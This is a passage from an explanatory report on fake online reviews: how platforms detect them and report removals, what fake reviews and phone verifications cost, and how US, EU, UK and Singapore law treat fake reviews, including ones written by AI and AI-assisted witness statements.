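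The method of verification can also affect a company's average rating. For the same company, unverified ratings on Trustpilot were about one star lower than verified ones before the dates that Lerman and colleagues examined. Some of the difference may come from fake negative reviews. Businesses may also invite mainly satisfied customers to leave verified reviews, while unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous. If Trustpilot dropped its unverified reviews, ratings would rise, and readers could not tell how much of the rise came from removing fakes and how much from losing honest complaints.

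### Account history and timing

An account with a long history is harder to fake than a new one. In a Which? investigation, *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, Walsh found a business with a Trustpilot score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, where 91% of the five-star reviewers had never reviewed anything else. Trustpilot had already put a warning about misleading behaviour on the business's page.

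Of the 61 million reviews that Trustpilot processed in 2024, at least 22 million came from people writing their first review. A rule against first reviews would have removed more than a third of the total, so it makes more sense to look for businesses where nearly all the praise comes from new accounts.

A shared device or internet address has innocent explanations too. Twenty guests may post from the same hotel's Wi-Fi, and a couple may share a laptop.

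Sudden bursts of reviews can reveal a campaign, unless the seller spaces them out as Reputifly did. Lerman and colleagues found short bursts of reviews after new AI models appeared, although they could not detect a rise in the total number. Honest customers can also cause a burst, for example when a shop emails all of them on the same day.

In April 2026 Google announced a stronger response to spikes of spam reviews. It will remove the fake reviews, pause new ones, alert the owner and show readers a banner explaining the pause (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*). One target is scammers who post one-star reviews and demand money to remove them. The pause limits the damage but also prevents genuine customers from posting.

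### Links among reviewers and sellers

Network detection ignores how a review reads and looks at which accounts have reviewed which sellers. In this invented example, six accounts have posted reviews of five products from unrelated sellers:

| Account | Kettle | Dog bed | Phone case | Garden hose | Toaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
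| Cal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Mei | Yes | | | | Yes |
| Tom | | Yes | | | Yes |
| Ivy | | | Yes | | |

All the reviews are well written and no two are alike. Ana's review of the dog bed mentions an elderly spaniel. But Ana, Ben and Cal have all reviewed the kettle, dog bed, phone case and hose. If the site links any two products that share at least two reviewers, those four all link to one another, and the toaster links to nothing.

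If Ana and Ben each picked four products at random from 10,000, the chance that they would pick the same four is about one in 400 trillion. Real shoppers' choices overlap more often because they aren't random. New parents often buy the same pram, bottles and cot, and neighbours may review the same café, dentist and plumber. An overlap is therefore more suspicious when nothing connects the sellers.

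Ana could review a few things she actually bought, but her overlap with Ben and Cal would remain. To remove it, a broker has to use each account for fewer clients. If 40 clients each want 20 reviews, a broker with only 20 accounts has to use all of them for every client, so every pair of clients shares 20 reviewers. With 800 accounts used once each, no two clients share a reviewer, but every review comes from an account with no history. Network checks and account-history checks work well together because avoiding one makes the other harder to pass.

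A study by He and colleagues tested the idea on about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers they had seen buying reviews, and on 2,714 competing products. They trained models on four kinds of evidence and tested them on products not used in training.

| Evidence | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 74.8% | 14.2% |
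| Text | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All four | 83.2% | 11.9% |

The results depended mostly on two network measures. The first, the clustering coefficient, measures how often products that share reviewers with a given product also share reviewers with each other. The second measures whether a product shares reviewers with well-connected products.

The network identified more products with bought reviews than any other single kind of evidence, but the text model wrongly flagged fewer than half as many products as the network did. More than a third of the products in the study were known to have bought reviews, and the share on a real site may be much lower. If 500 of 10,000 products had bought reviews, the combined model would catch 416 of them and wrongly flag about 1,130 others, so only about one flag in four would be correct. Some of the competing products may also have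 bought reviews without the researchers knowing, in which case the true error rate is lower.

He and colleagues then sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups without using data on which sellers had bought reviews. Two of the groups contained only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those the trained model identified as having bought reviews. This suggests that a platform could find suspicious clusters without known examples, but both methods relied on the network, so neither independently confirms the other.

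New products are harder to judge. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) notes that thousands of products appear on Amazon every day, and that a group of fake reviewers can dominate a product's first reviews before the network has much history.

If a platform bans every product in a suspicious cluster, a seller can also get a competitor's product banned by buying obvious fake reviews for it. For this reason, He and colleagues prefer to make suspected products less visible in search results. This would remove the benefit of fake reviews and do less harm when the platform makes a mistake, but a framed seller would still lose sales.

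### The latest removal figures

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million it received, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Automated systems caught more than 90% of them. In 2024 the company removed 4.5 million, or 7.4%. Amazon said it blocked more than 275 million suspected fakes in 2024, but gave only "hundreds of millions" for 2025. Tripadvisor reports every two years, so its latest figures cover 2024.

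| Platform and year | Reviews | Removed or blocked | Suspected AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 70 million submitted | 7.8 million fake | |
| Amazon, 2025 | | Hundreds of millions suspected fake | |
| Google Maps, 2025 | Over 1 billion published | 292 million that broke its policies | |
| Yelp, 2025 | About 22 million submitted | 11% by staff, for any breach | Nearly 500,000 |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million submitted | 2.7 million fraudulent | 214,000 |

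The platforms count different things. Google's total covers every breach of its review policies, which can include abuse as well as fake reviews. Yelp says its staff removed 3% of reviews in 2024 and 11% in 2025. An airline phone scam may explain part of that increase. Yelp closed more than 1.3 million accounts in 2025, mainly because of such scams, and it removes an account's reviews when it closes the account for deception.

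A rise in the number of fake reviews a platform finds can mean more fakes, better detection or a stricter policy. Tripadvisor found more than twice as many fakes in 2024 as in 2022, and a company vice president said stronger detection was one reason, according to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*.

The number removed also mixes correct decisions with mistakes:

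removed = (fakes × share caught) + (honest reviews × share wrongly removed)

Readers know only the figure on the left. Both invented sites below received 10,000 reviews and removed 11% of them.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews submitted | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Fake reviews removed | 950 | 1,080 |
| Honest reviews removed | 150 | 20 |
| Fake reviews still online | 50 | 1,920 |

Site A has almost no fake reviews left, but it has also removed reviews from 150 honest customers. On Site B, more than a fifth of the published reviews are fake. Both sites could announce that they had removed 1,100 reviews. If automated systems had made 90% of the removals, that figure would describe how the sites worked but would not measure how many removals were correct.

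To tell the two sites apart, an auditor could check a random sample of published and removed reviews against order records or interviews with customers. The number of removals that a platform reversed on appeal would also help, but the announcements from Amazon, Google, Yelp and Tripadvisor do not include it.

### Fake reviews and AI-written reviews

Removal totals are a poor measure of AI use. Tripadvisor lists its 214,000 AI-generated reviews separately from its 2.7 million fraudulent ones. Over half of the fraudulent reviews were by owners, employees or others with ties to the business they praised, who could have written them with or without a chatbot. Tripadvisor also removed 360,000 reviews linked to schemes in which businesses rewarded staff for positive reviews. Real guests could have written some of those in their own words after staff asked for them.

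When a business attracts sudden public attention, angry people who have never been there may also post fake reviews. Yelp removed more than 80,000 reviews from US pages after such incidents in 2025.

An AI-written review can also be honest, but Yelp prohibits reviewers from using third-party AI tools to write reviews. A customer who asks a chatbot to turn accurate notes into a paragraph therefore breaks the rule. Tripadvisor removes reviews that it identifies as AI-written, partly to avoid what it calls a "sea of sameness". Sameness is a reasonable concern because it can make reviews less useful, but it doesn't show whether the guest stayed at the hotel.

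These bans are simple to explain, and they spare the platform from deciding how much help is too much. They are hard to enforce fairly because text detectors make mistakes on short reviews. The bans may also discourage people who write in a second language or have dyslexia. A narrower rule could allow help with wording, forbid invented details and ask reviewers to disclose what the tool did.

Yelp bans third-party tools but could still offer its own drafting tool. A platform with such a tool could keep the customer's notes and compare them with the finished review, which would be better evidence than a detector's estimate. If the customer wrote "leaks, returned it" and the draft included praise for the quiet motor, the platform could ask about the motor before publishing. But a paid reviewer could type false notes into the same tool.

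### Undercover purchases

Outsiders can test a platform by buying fake reviews and seeing whether they appear. For the investigation Walsh describes, Which? invented a business called Gold Lion Labs and hired Xealme, one of many brokers that sell fake reviews. The cheapest reviews on this market cost £4. The Star's *Online platforms failing to filter out fake reviews, says consumer group* (2022) reported the results in July.

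Eleven reviews appeared on Facebook in one day, and 19 on Google within a week. Reviews on Trustpilot took longer, but within three weeks the business had 19 five-star reviews there and a score of 4.6, compared with a category average of 3.6. One of the Trustpilot reviewers wrote in French that the company and its reviews were fake, and a second posted the same text within two days.

Walsh then traced the reviewers' other reviews through their public profiles, much as a network detector would. Nineteen Facebook profiles that had reviewed Gold Lion Labs had also reviewed the same 168 businesses. One person had praised a mobile mechanic in London, a bed shop near Leeds and a bail bondsman in Connecticut. Facebook had the information to find this pattern too, since a journalist could find it by hand.

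Trustpilot removed suspected fake reviews from the businesses involved and sent a legal demand to the broker Xealme, which then withdrew its Trustpilot service. Google said that reviews must reflect real experiences and that it monitors for fraud around the clock. Facebook's owner, Meta, said it was investigating the accounts and had put extensive time and resources into the problem. Facebook at first removed 18 of the 29 profiles that Which? had reported, and took more than a month to remove the rest.

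Some of the same profiles had also attacked a real sole trader. Eleven negative reviews cut his Facebook rating from five stars to below three overnight. His customers reported the reviews, but Facebook replied that they did not break its rules.

The test proves that fakes could get through, but it cannot show what share did, because the platforms may have blocked other attempts by the broker. It also predates the platforms' latest detection systems. In a later Which? investigation in 2023, Walsh found 14 Facebook groups, with more than 62,000 members in total, that traded reviews for Amazon, Google and Trustpilot.

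The trade was still going on in October 2026, according to *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Osborne describes sellers openly seeking Amazon and Google reviews through Facebook and specialist websites, and asks whether platforms have a financial interest in letting the trade continue. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining that question for Amazon but has made no finding against the company.

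Amazon's public statements emphasise enforcement. In 2025, its legal actions led to the closure of more than 100 websites that had tried to promote fake reviews or scams. Amazon also acknowledges that its systems are imperfect and asks customers and sellers to report what those systems miss. These statements are compatible with Osborne's account, since a company can block hundreds of millions of fake reviews and still leave a profitable market for the rest.

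Osborne wants regulators to make platforms impose harsher penalties, including suspensions, lower search rankings and warnings to consumers. She also wants social media companies to restrict searches for review groups and check their advertisers more carefully. This would address a weakness in checks limited to the review site, because much of the recruitment happens elsewhere. Yelp made more than 1,020 reports to other platforms about such activity in 2025, and 60% of its reports led to action.

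### The price of a better rating

Which? (2021) bought ten Facebook recommendations from one seller for about £6.50 and ten from another for £99. In the same year it paid £108 for 20 Google reviews, or £5.40 each, according to Verdict.

*Suspicious Perfection* (2026), a theoretical paper on ratings, models how many fake reviews a seller needs to reach a target. If a product has *n* honest reviews with an average of *x*, the number of five-star fakes that would raise the average to *z* is:

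*n* × (*z* − *x*) / (5 − *z*)

The number rises steeply as the average approaches five stars, because a five-star review is then only slightly above the average. The table shows the cost for a kettle with 100 honest reviews averaging 3.8. It uses £4, the lowest broker price Which? gave, and £17.50, the cost of a refunded purchase in the earlier example.

| Target average | Five-star fakes needed | Cost at £4 each | Cost at £17.50 each |
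|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 20 | £80 | £350 |
| 4.5 | 140 | £560 | £2,450 |
| 4.8 | 500 | £2,000 | £8,750 |

Blocking fake reviews also raises the price of inflating a rating. To get 140 fakes online, the seller needs 280 attempts if the platform stops half of them and 1,400 if it stops 90%. A large business might still pay if the higher rating brought in enough sales. A new product with only ten honest reviews needs a tenth as many fakes, which is another reason to check early reviews closely.

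Phone checks add much less to the cost. Many platforms text a code to each new user, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these prices. Over the year to July 2025, access to a number for verifying an Amazon account cost $0.12 on average, far less than Which? paid for most of the reviews it bought.

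The price of a verification depends heavily on the country. It averaged $4.93 in Japan but only $0.10 in the UK, mainly because SIM card prices and photo identification rules differ. An attacker can often avoid the expensive countries by registering a Facebook account in a cheap one and using it elsewhere. A platform could make that harder by checking whether an account's history fits the places it reviews, though it would have to allow for tourists.

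Some cheap verifications do not work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Many platforms block virtual numbers, so sellers of reliable verifications need physical SIM cards and large banks of phones, known as SIM farms. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, and the Cambridge team says its index can track whether the law raises the price of verifications.

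## What the law requires of reviews

The UK's law on SIM farms targets equipment for making fake accounts, while other laws deal with the reviews themselves. Most of these depend far more on whether a review misleads shoppers about a customer's experience than on whether a person or a model wrote it.

The US Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials is one of the most detailed laws on reviews. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, issued it in August 2024, and it took effect on 21 October. The FTC could already act against deceptive reviews under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which broadly bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Rule prohibits specific practices and lets the FTC go straight to federal court to seek civil penalties of more than $53,000 per violation (*Seeing Stars*, National Law Review, 2026). Shoppers cannot sue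 under the Rule.

The FTC began work on the Rule in November 2022. According to the FTC's official notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), most commenters supported it. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association with over 700 members, disputed the claim that businesses could comply at minimal cost. Its evidence was two surveys with 18 and 19 replies, and the hearing's presiding officer could not determine whether the claim was correct.

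The FTC dropped one proposal, a specific ban on moving reviews from one product to a substantially different one. The moved reviews may all be honest accounts from real customers, but they describe a different product. The general ban on deception still applies to this practice.

### What the Rule bans

The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) reprints the Rule in full. A business may not write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents any of these:

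- that the reviewer exists
- that the reviewer used the product or otherwise had experience with it
- what the reviewer's experience was.

A star rating counts as a review even without text. The list covers invented people and invented experience, but not who chose the words.

It does not cover insincere opinions either. In answers to common questions from businesses, FTC staff distinguish what a reviewer experienced from the reviewer's opinion of it. Someone who says a kettle lasted a year when it broke in a week has misrepresented an experience, while someone who claims to like the look of a kettle they find ugly has misrepresented only an opinion.

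A separate ban on buying opinions closes part of this gap. A business may pay for reviews, but it may not require them to be positive or negative, even by implication. The staff's example of an implied requirement is a $5 coupon for customers who "tell us how much you loved your visit". The refund schemes on Amazon, in which a seller repays the price after a five-star review, break this ban even if the reviewer used the product and reviewed it accurately. Disclosing the refund would not make the scheme lawful. The ban makes the seller liable but not the reviewer who takes the money.

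Owners, executives and managers who review their own business must clearly disclose their connection to it. When they ask employees or close relatives for reviews, they must tell them to disclose their connection too. The Rule also bans falsely presenting a company-controlled review site as independent, suppressing criticism in certain ways, and buying or selling fake followers and other fake signs of popularity.

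### What a business has to know

The Rule treats those who produce fake reviews more strictly than those who buy them. A broker who writes or sells a fake review violates the Rule even if the broker did not know it was false. A business that buys a review, or gets one from its own staff or their relatives, violates the ban on fake reviews only if it "knew or should have known" that the review was false. In either case, courts can impose civil penalties only for knowing violations.

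The "should have known" standard applies when a business ignores obvious warning signs, but it does not oblige the business to investigate every review. The staff give the example of a company that hires a third party to generate reviews by giving out free samples. The company ought to be suspicious if reviews appear too soon after purchase for anyone to have tried the product, if unusually many arrive in a short time, or if they describe the wrong product. A client who edits invented reviews before they go online, as some of Reputifly's clients did in Singapore, could hardly claim not to have known.

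### When a platform is liable

A site that merely hosts reviews is not liable under the Rule for fake ones that other people post. This exemption also covers a shop that publishes reviews of the products it sells, asks buyers to leave them and calculates an average rating. The staff state that hosts have no duty under the Rule to screen reviews or contact reviewers. The Rule therefore requires none of the purchase, account or network checks that platforms use.

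The exemption is reasonable in that a small shop cannot tell which of its reviews are honest. If it were liable for every fake, it might delete anything doubtful, including genuine complaints. But the exemption also allows a site to do nothing about fake reviews, benefit from the sales they bring in, and still comply with the Rule.

A host loses this protection if it writes fake reviews, buys reviews that it should have known were false, or copies a customer's review into an advertisement. The copied review becomes a testimonial, and the host is liable if it should have known that the testimonial was false.

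A business that withholds reviews because they are negative may not present the reviews on its site as most or all of those it received. Putting five-star reviews first does not violate the Rule, but FTC staff warn that making negative reviews hard to find could violate the FTC Act.

A site may withhold reviews that it reasonably believes are fake, provided that it applies the same criteria to praise and criticism. A shop that ran an AI-text detector only on one-star reviews could therefore lose this defence. Any genuine reviews wrongly flagged would all be critical ones, while AI-written praise would be published unchecked.

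### A truthful review that AI wrote

The Rule does not mention AI. Suppose Mei has used her kettle for a month and gives a chatbot accurate notes saying that it boils quickly but the lid sticks. The chatbot turns the notes into a 100-word review, which she reads and posts. Nothing in the Rule makes this unlawful, because Mei exists, she used the kettle, and the review describes what happened.

She would not be liable under the Rule even if the review were false, because its provisions on what reviews say apply to businesses and not to ordinary consumers. The result changes when a business is involved:

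| What happens | Result under the Rule |
|---|---|
| Mei posts a chatbot's accurate version of her notes | No violation |
| The chatbot adds that the kettle has lasted two years, and Mei posts it on her own initiative | The review is false, but nobody is liable |
| The seller paid Mei for that review, and the kettle went on sale last month | The seller should have known, and is probably liable |
| The seller pays Mei only if she gives five stars, and her review is accurate | The seller is liable for buying a positive review |
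| The seller has a chatbot invent a customer and posts the review | The seller is liable |

The falsehood also has to be material, meaning that it could affect what people buy. An invented two-year lifespan for the kettle could do so, but a made-up detail such as Mei first using it on a rainy morning would not.

A business may draft a testimonial for a customer, but FTC staff advise against doing so without a reasonable basis for believing that it is true of that customer's experience. The staff similarly say that an AI-generated avatar presenting a testimonial in an advertisement violates the Rule only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. The FTC worded the Rule so that it would not prohibit virtual influencers, but using such an avatar could still be deceptive under the FTC Act.

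Lawful reviews can still break a platform's own rules. Yelp bans third-party AI writing tools, so it would remove Mei's review if it discovered that Mei had used a chatbot. A removal under that ban is not a finding that the reviewer lied.

### Enforcement since December 2025

The FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025. It had already alleged a violation of the Rule in its case against Growth Cave, which mainly concerned false claims about earnings, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). Growth Cave had allegedly published testimonials from people without disclosing that they worked for the company. Patterson, a lawyer at Covington, nevertheless describes the letters as the first public enforcement action under the Rule.

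The letters were the first sign that the FTC would pursue companies over reviews alone. They drew on consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves. The template gives the example of a company that paid employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family, and got reviews from people who had never used its products or services. Recipients had five business days to explain how they would comply. The letters were not formal findings, and the FTC has not published what each recipient did.

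Several court and administrative cases followed in 2026.

| Action | Rule invoked | Main allegation about reviews | AI-written reviews alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten warning letters, December 2025 | Yes | Fabrication and paid praise, in the template's example | Not in the template |
| TruHeight, April 2026 | Yes | Fabrication and paid praise | None reported |
| Premium Home Service, May 2026 | Yes | Fabrication | None reported |
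| Digital Forensics, October 2026 | Not reported | Fabrication and suppression | None reported |
| GovAssist and Entry, October 2026 | Unclear | Fabrication | Unclear |
| SHEIN, November 2026 | Not reported | Suppression | None reported |

**TruHeight** sold a dietary supplement that it claimed would make children and teenagers taller. The FTC alleged that the company offered customers incentives for five-star reviews, had employees post fake reviews, and created fake social media profiles to praise the product. The FTC applied the Rule only to conduct after its effective date, and much of the complaint concerned the health claims rather than the reviews. The supplement's makers agreed to a proposed settlement.

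**Premium Home Service** allegedly advertised local home repair businesses across the country but employed no technicians. After a referral from the FTC, the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued the company and its owner on 11 May 2026. According to the complaint, as summarised by Covington's blog Inside Privacy, the defendants, their employees and their relatives posted five-star reviews of the invented businesses, used photographs of real people to make the reviews look legitimate, and bought more fake reviews from others. The government is seeking civil penalties and an order to stop.

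**Digital Forensics** sold help to people when criminals threatened to release intimate images of them. In October, the FTC (2026) announced that a federal court had temporarily halted the company's activities. The company displayed a five-star rating based on 3,542 reviews, according to Radar Digital's *FTC accuses Digital Forensics of US$ 60 million fraud* (2026). The complaint alleges that the company paid Uber drivers to post "fabricated testimonials using staged photos", as quoted by Smalley (2026) in the security news site The Record. Like Reputifly's hired posters, the drivers could have passed a check that they were human.

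The company also allegedly told customers that they would get partial refunds only if they removed negative reviews. The Rule probably does not cover that. It bans threats and intimidation, but FTC staff say it does not prohibit offering customers something to take down criticism. The FTC would have to rely on the FTC Act, under which such an offer can be an unfair practice. The alleged scheme began in February 2023, so the FTC would also have to rely on the Act for any fake reviews from before the Rule took effect in October 2024.

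The FTC sued GovAssist, Entry and their owner, Scott Zuckerman, in Puerto Rico (Diaz, 2026, *Lawsuit Filed Against Two Companies for Alleged Passport Service Scams*). The companies allegedly posed as the US government to sell passport services, and collected more than $40 million. The title of the FTC's announcement (2026) lists fake reviews among the allegations, alongside deceptive advertisements and misleading promises. *Phony visa application and passport sites face U.S. government crackdown* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Zuckerman is a former spyware maker and that this is the second federal lawsuit against him.

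**SHEIN**, the online fashion retailer, agreed to pay $100 million to settle an FTC complaint, filed on 24 November, about which reviews it published. *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026) describes an automated system that allegedly approved four- and five-star reviews immediately if they contained certain helpful words, but put lower-rated reviews with the same words through extra screening, which delayed or blocked them. The company also allegedly suppressed reviews from shoppers who had returned their purchases, while presenting the published reviews as an accurate picture of what buyers thought.

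Even if real customers honestly wrote every review that SHEIN published, shoppers would still have seen a misleading rating. Suppose 100 buyers rate a dress, with 60 giving it five stars and 40 giving it two. The true average is 3.8, but if the site withholds half of the two-star reviews, the published average rises to 4.25.

The alleged screening of low ratings closely resembles what the Rule prohibits. It is less clear whether the Rule prohibits excluding people who returned items, because it covers reviews that a business withholds for their rating or negative sentiment, and some people return a dress they liked because it was the wrong size. The general ban on deception covers both practices.

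The case also covered late deliveries, customer service and claims about cotton and suppliers, so the payment does not show how seriously the FTC took the reviews. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said SHEIN had misled millions of people about matters including "the authenticity of its customer reviews", according to CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims* (2026). SHEIN told the Associated Press that the settlement was not an admission of liability and that it disagreed with parts of the FTC's account (D'Innocenzio, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, 2026). If the court approves the order, SHEIN must stop suppressing negative reviews and reviews from people who returned items, and must file compliance reports for six years.

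The reported allegations in these cases concern payments, insiders and moderation settings. A regulator can prove these from bank records, messages and a company's own software without deciding who or what wrote a review, so courts have yet to test how the Rule applies to reviews written by AI.

The maximum penalty is large compared with the price of fake reviews. The 140 fake reviews that would lift a kettle's rating from 3.8 to 4.5 cost £560 at the cheapest broker's rate. If a court counted each review as a separate violation and imposed the maximum, the penalty would be about $7.4 million. But a court may impose far less, and sellers will also consider how likely they are to get caught. Ten letters and a few cases in two years suggest the chance is low for a small business.

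### Rytr and liability for a tool

In 2024, before the Rule took effect, the FTC brought a case against Rytr, which sold AI writing tools, including one that generated customer reviews. The FTC alleged that this tool added material details unrelated to what the user had typed, so any review a user posted from it would almost certainly be false. One user had generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Rytr settled, and the order barred it from offering the review service.

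The FTC did not allege that any of these reviews had appeared online. Two of its five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. According to DLA Piper, they thought the alleged conduct was neither deceptive nor unfair, and that the case would hold back new AI products.

The main dispute was over "means and instrumentalities", a doctrine that can make a company liable for supplying others with the means to deceive. The doctrine is easy to apply to someone who prints false labels for a merchant, but harder to apply to a program that can help both honest and dishonest users.

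The case for holding Rytr liable is that its tool supplied the false details. A word processor reproduces only what the user types, but according to the complaint, Rytr's tool would return a detailed story that the user had not supplied. An honest customer would have to check every sentence and remove the inventions. At least one user generated 83,000 reviews of removal companies, far more than a real customer could need, and was probably producing fakes or templates for them in bulk.

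The argument against holding the tool's maker liable is that a draft on a user's screen has not deceived anybody, and the user may correct it or never publish it. If the possibility of misuse were enough, the maker of every general chatbot would be liable, because any chatbot can write a fake review. The number of reviews one user generated is evidence about that user, and the FTC could have pursued whoever posted them.

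In December 2025, with Ferguson now chairman, the FTC set the order aside on its own initiative, which it very rarely does. DLA Piper reports that the agency cited the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which directed it to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. Ferguson and the other remaining commissioner, Mark Meador, found that the alleged facts did not violate the FTC Act and that ending the order was in the public interest. The FTC sent the ten warning letters the same day, so it increased pressure on businesses that use fake reviews while dropping its case against a company whose tool could write them.

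The lack of any published review was a serious weakness in the original case against Rytr. But the reasoning for setting the order aside is less persuasive when a tool routinely invents facts than when it merely could. A narrower order could have required Rytr to limit bulk generation and to include in its drafts only what the user had supplied, while leaving Mei free to use the tool for her kettle review.

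The Rule would not have settled the matter. It bans businesses from creating or selling fake reviews, even if they did not know the reviews were fake. But it defines a consumer review as an evaluation that somebody has submitted and a site has published, so a draft from a tool like Rytr's is not a review if nobody posts it. If a user did post one, a court would have to decide whether the user, the software company or both had created it.

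### Duties on platforms in the UK and the EU

European law puts more responsibility on the sites that publish reviews. Under a 2019 EU directive that has applied since May 2022, a trader that gives consumers access to reviews must tell them whether and how it makes sure the reviewers bought or used the product. Traders may not claim that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. The directive also bans traders from submitting false reviews or commissioning others to do so.

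The UK goes further. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews and those that conceal a payment or other incentive. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

The three approaches give different results for a shop that hosts reviews and does not check them at all:

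| What the shop tells readers | US Rule | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No violation | Probably a violation | Probably a violation |
| That it does not check its reviews | No violation | Meets the duty to inform | Probably a violation |
| That all its reviewers are real customers | No violation, but may be deceptive under the FTC Act | Violation | Violation |

The EU's duty to inform is easy to meet and lets careful sites advertise their checks. But it helps only shoppers who read the notice, and even they can't tell from it which reviews are fake. The British duty can reduce the number of fakes, but what counts as reasonable depends on the site. A marketplace with millions of reviews can analyse its network of accounts, while a village bakery might only compare new reviews with its orders.

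The British duty could also encourage sites to remove too much. A site that deleted everything a text detector flagged might lose more genuine reviews than AI-written ones, which would be hard to call proportionate. It would also be screening for AI authorship, while the Act defines a fake review as one that purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but does not. Mei's chatbot-written review is therefore not fake in the UK either.

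British law also bans offering traders services that facilitate fake reviews. This lets the UK regulator act against a tool like Rytr's more directly than the US regulator can under the American doctrine, but it would still have to show that the service facilitated fake reviews and did not just help customers with their wording.

Both review platforms and the businesses on them can face penalties. In March 2026 Italy fined Trustpilot €4 million, and the company objected to the decision.

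### Real customers, invented reviews

Lambency Detailing, the Singapore car detailer that posted ChatGPT-written reviews in its customers' names, is a difficult case for any law that defines fake reviews by whether the experience was false. The customers were real and had received the service, but they hadn't written the reviews, and the business made up the opinions in them.

Singapore's fair trading law easily covered these reviews because it broadly bans misleading consumers. CCCS treated them as an unfair trade practice because they could make people think the service was better received than it was. The same reasoning would apply if an employee had written every word.

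It is less clear that the American Rule applies. A five-star review would be false if the customer was disappointed, but if she was delighted, an accurate description of the service might not misrepresent her experience, even though she never wrote it. The ban on undisclosed reviews by insiders is simpler to apply, because an owner or manager who reviews the business must disclose the connection whether or not the review is accurate. The FTC could also use the general ban on deception.

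The remedy in Singapore was a set of undertakings, not a fine. The company agreed to contact customers whose details it had used between October 2024 and January 2025, and to run a channel for six months through which customers could report fake reviews. It has eight working days to remove any review that proves to be fake, and it must publish notices admitting what it did. Its director also gave a personal undertaking, which covers any other business he controls. Asking customers makes sense because only they can say for certain that they did not write the reviews.

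CCCS announced no action against Sgcarmart, whose QR code had let the company post without an account. Sgcarmart told CCCS it was considering confirmation by text message or email. This would help only if the message reached the customer. A business that fills in the form on a customer's behalf can enter its own phone number or email address, and Sgcarmart could detect this only if it had the customer's contact details from an independent source.

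## Witness statements and public comments

A business can post a review in a customer's name partly because nobody will question the customer about it. Courts take statements from named people, whom the other side can question and a judge can punish. This makes a witness accountable for a statement's content, but it doesn't show who wrote the statement.

### How a court ties a statement to a witness

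Suppose Mei's kettle catches fire and she sues the manufacturer in England. Her signed witness statement identifies her and ends with a statement of truth, in which she declares that she believes the facts in it are true and accepts that lying in it could lead to proceedings for contempt of court. Some procedures instead require an affidavit, which the witness swears or affirms before an authorised person such as a solicitor.

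Mei should describe what she knows personally. If she saw the flames but heard about the smoke from a neighbour, she has to say so. At trial, her written statement normally replaces an initial spoken account, and the manufacturer's barrister then cross-examines her on it. The barrister might ask where she was standing, what she noticed first and why she told the fire service something different. Someone who was in the kitchen can usually answer such questions, while someone who invented the fire is likely to contradict herself or the physical evidence.

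Cross-examination tests whether Mei had the experience she describes. It reveals much less about who chose the words "sparks issued from the base of the appliance". By signing the statement, she becomes as responsible for those words as if she had written them.

Cross-examination is also better at exposing lies than honest mistakes. If a draft contains a detail that Mei never mentioned, she may strike it out, or she may reread it before the trial until she seems to remember it, and would then defend it sincerely. Many civil cases settle before trial, so nobody questions the witness.

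### Lawyers' drafts and chatbots' drafts

Lawyers were helping to write witness statements long before chatbots existed. Solicitors usually prepare them, according to *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, which advises judges and rule-makers on civil justice in England and Wales. The general rule is that a statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable, and a lawyer who transcribes what the witness says complies with it.

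Stricter English rules, known as Practice Direction 57AC, cover trial statements in the Business and Property Courts. A lawyer may be mainly responsible for drafting a statement, but its content may not go beyond the record of what the witness said. The lawyer should avoid leading questions and must sign a certificate. Under these rules, a lawyer may still have arranged the witness's "own words".

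The Council acknowledged that a lawyer might want AI to find a better way to express what a witness had said, as the lawyer might do unaided, but thought this would probably break the stricter rules. One reason to treat the two differently is that a solicitor can lose the right to practise for inventing evidence, a penalty that can't apply to a chatbot. A chatbot may also fill a gap with a detail that is common in accounts of kitchen fires but was absent from this one. But a solicitor works for one side and so has a motive to strengthen the evidence, which means the comparison doesn't always favour the human.

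The Council warned that AI-assisted witness statements could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or a recording of the interview. These records would help to expose changes to the witness's account.

### Restrictions in Australia

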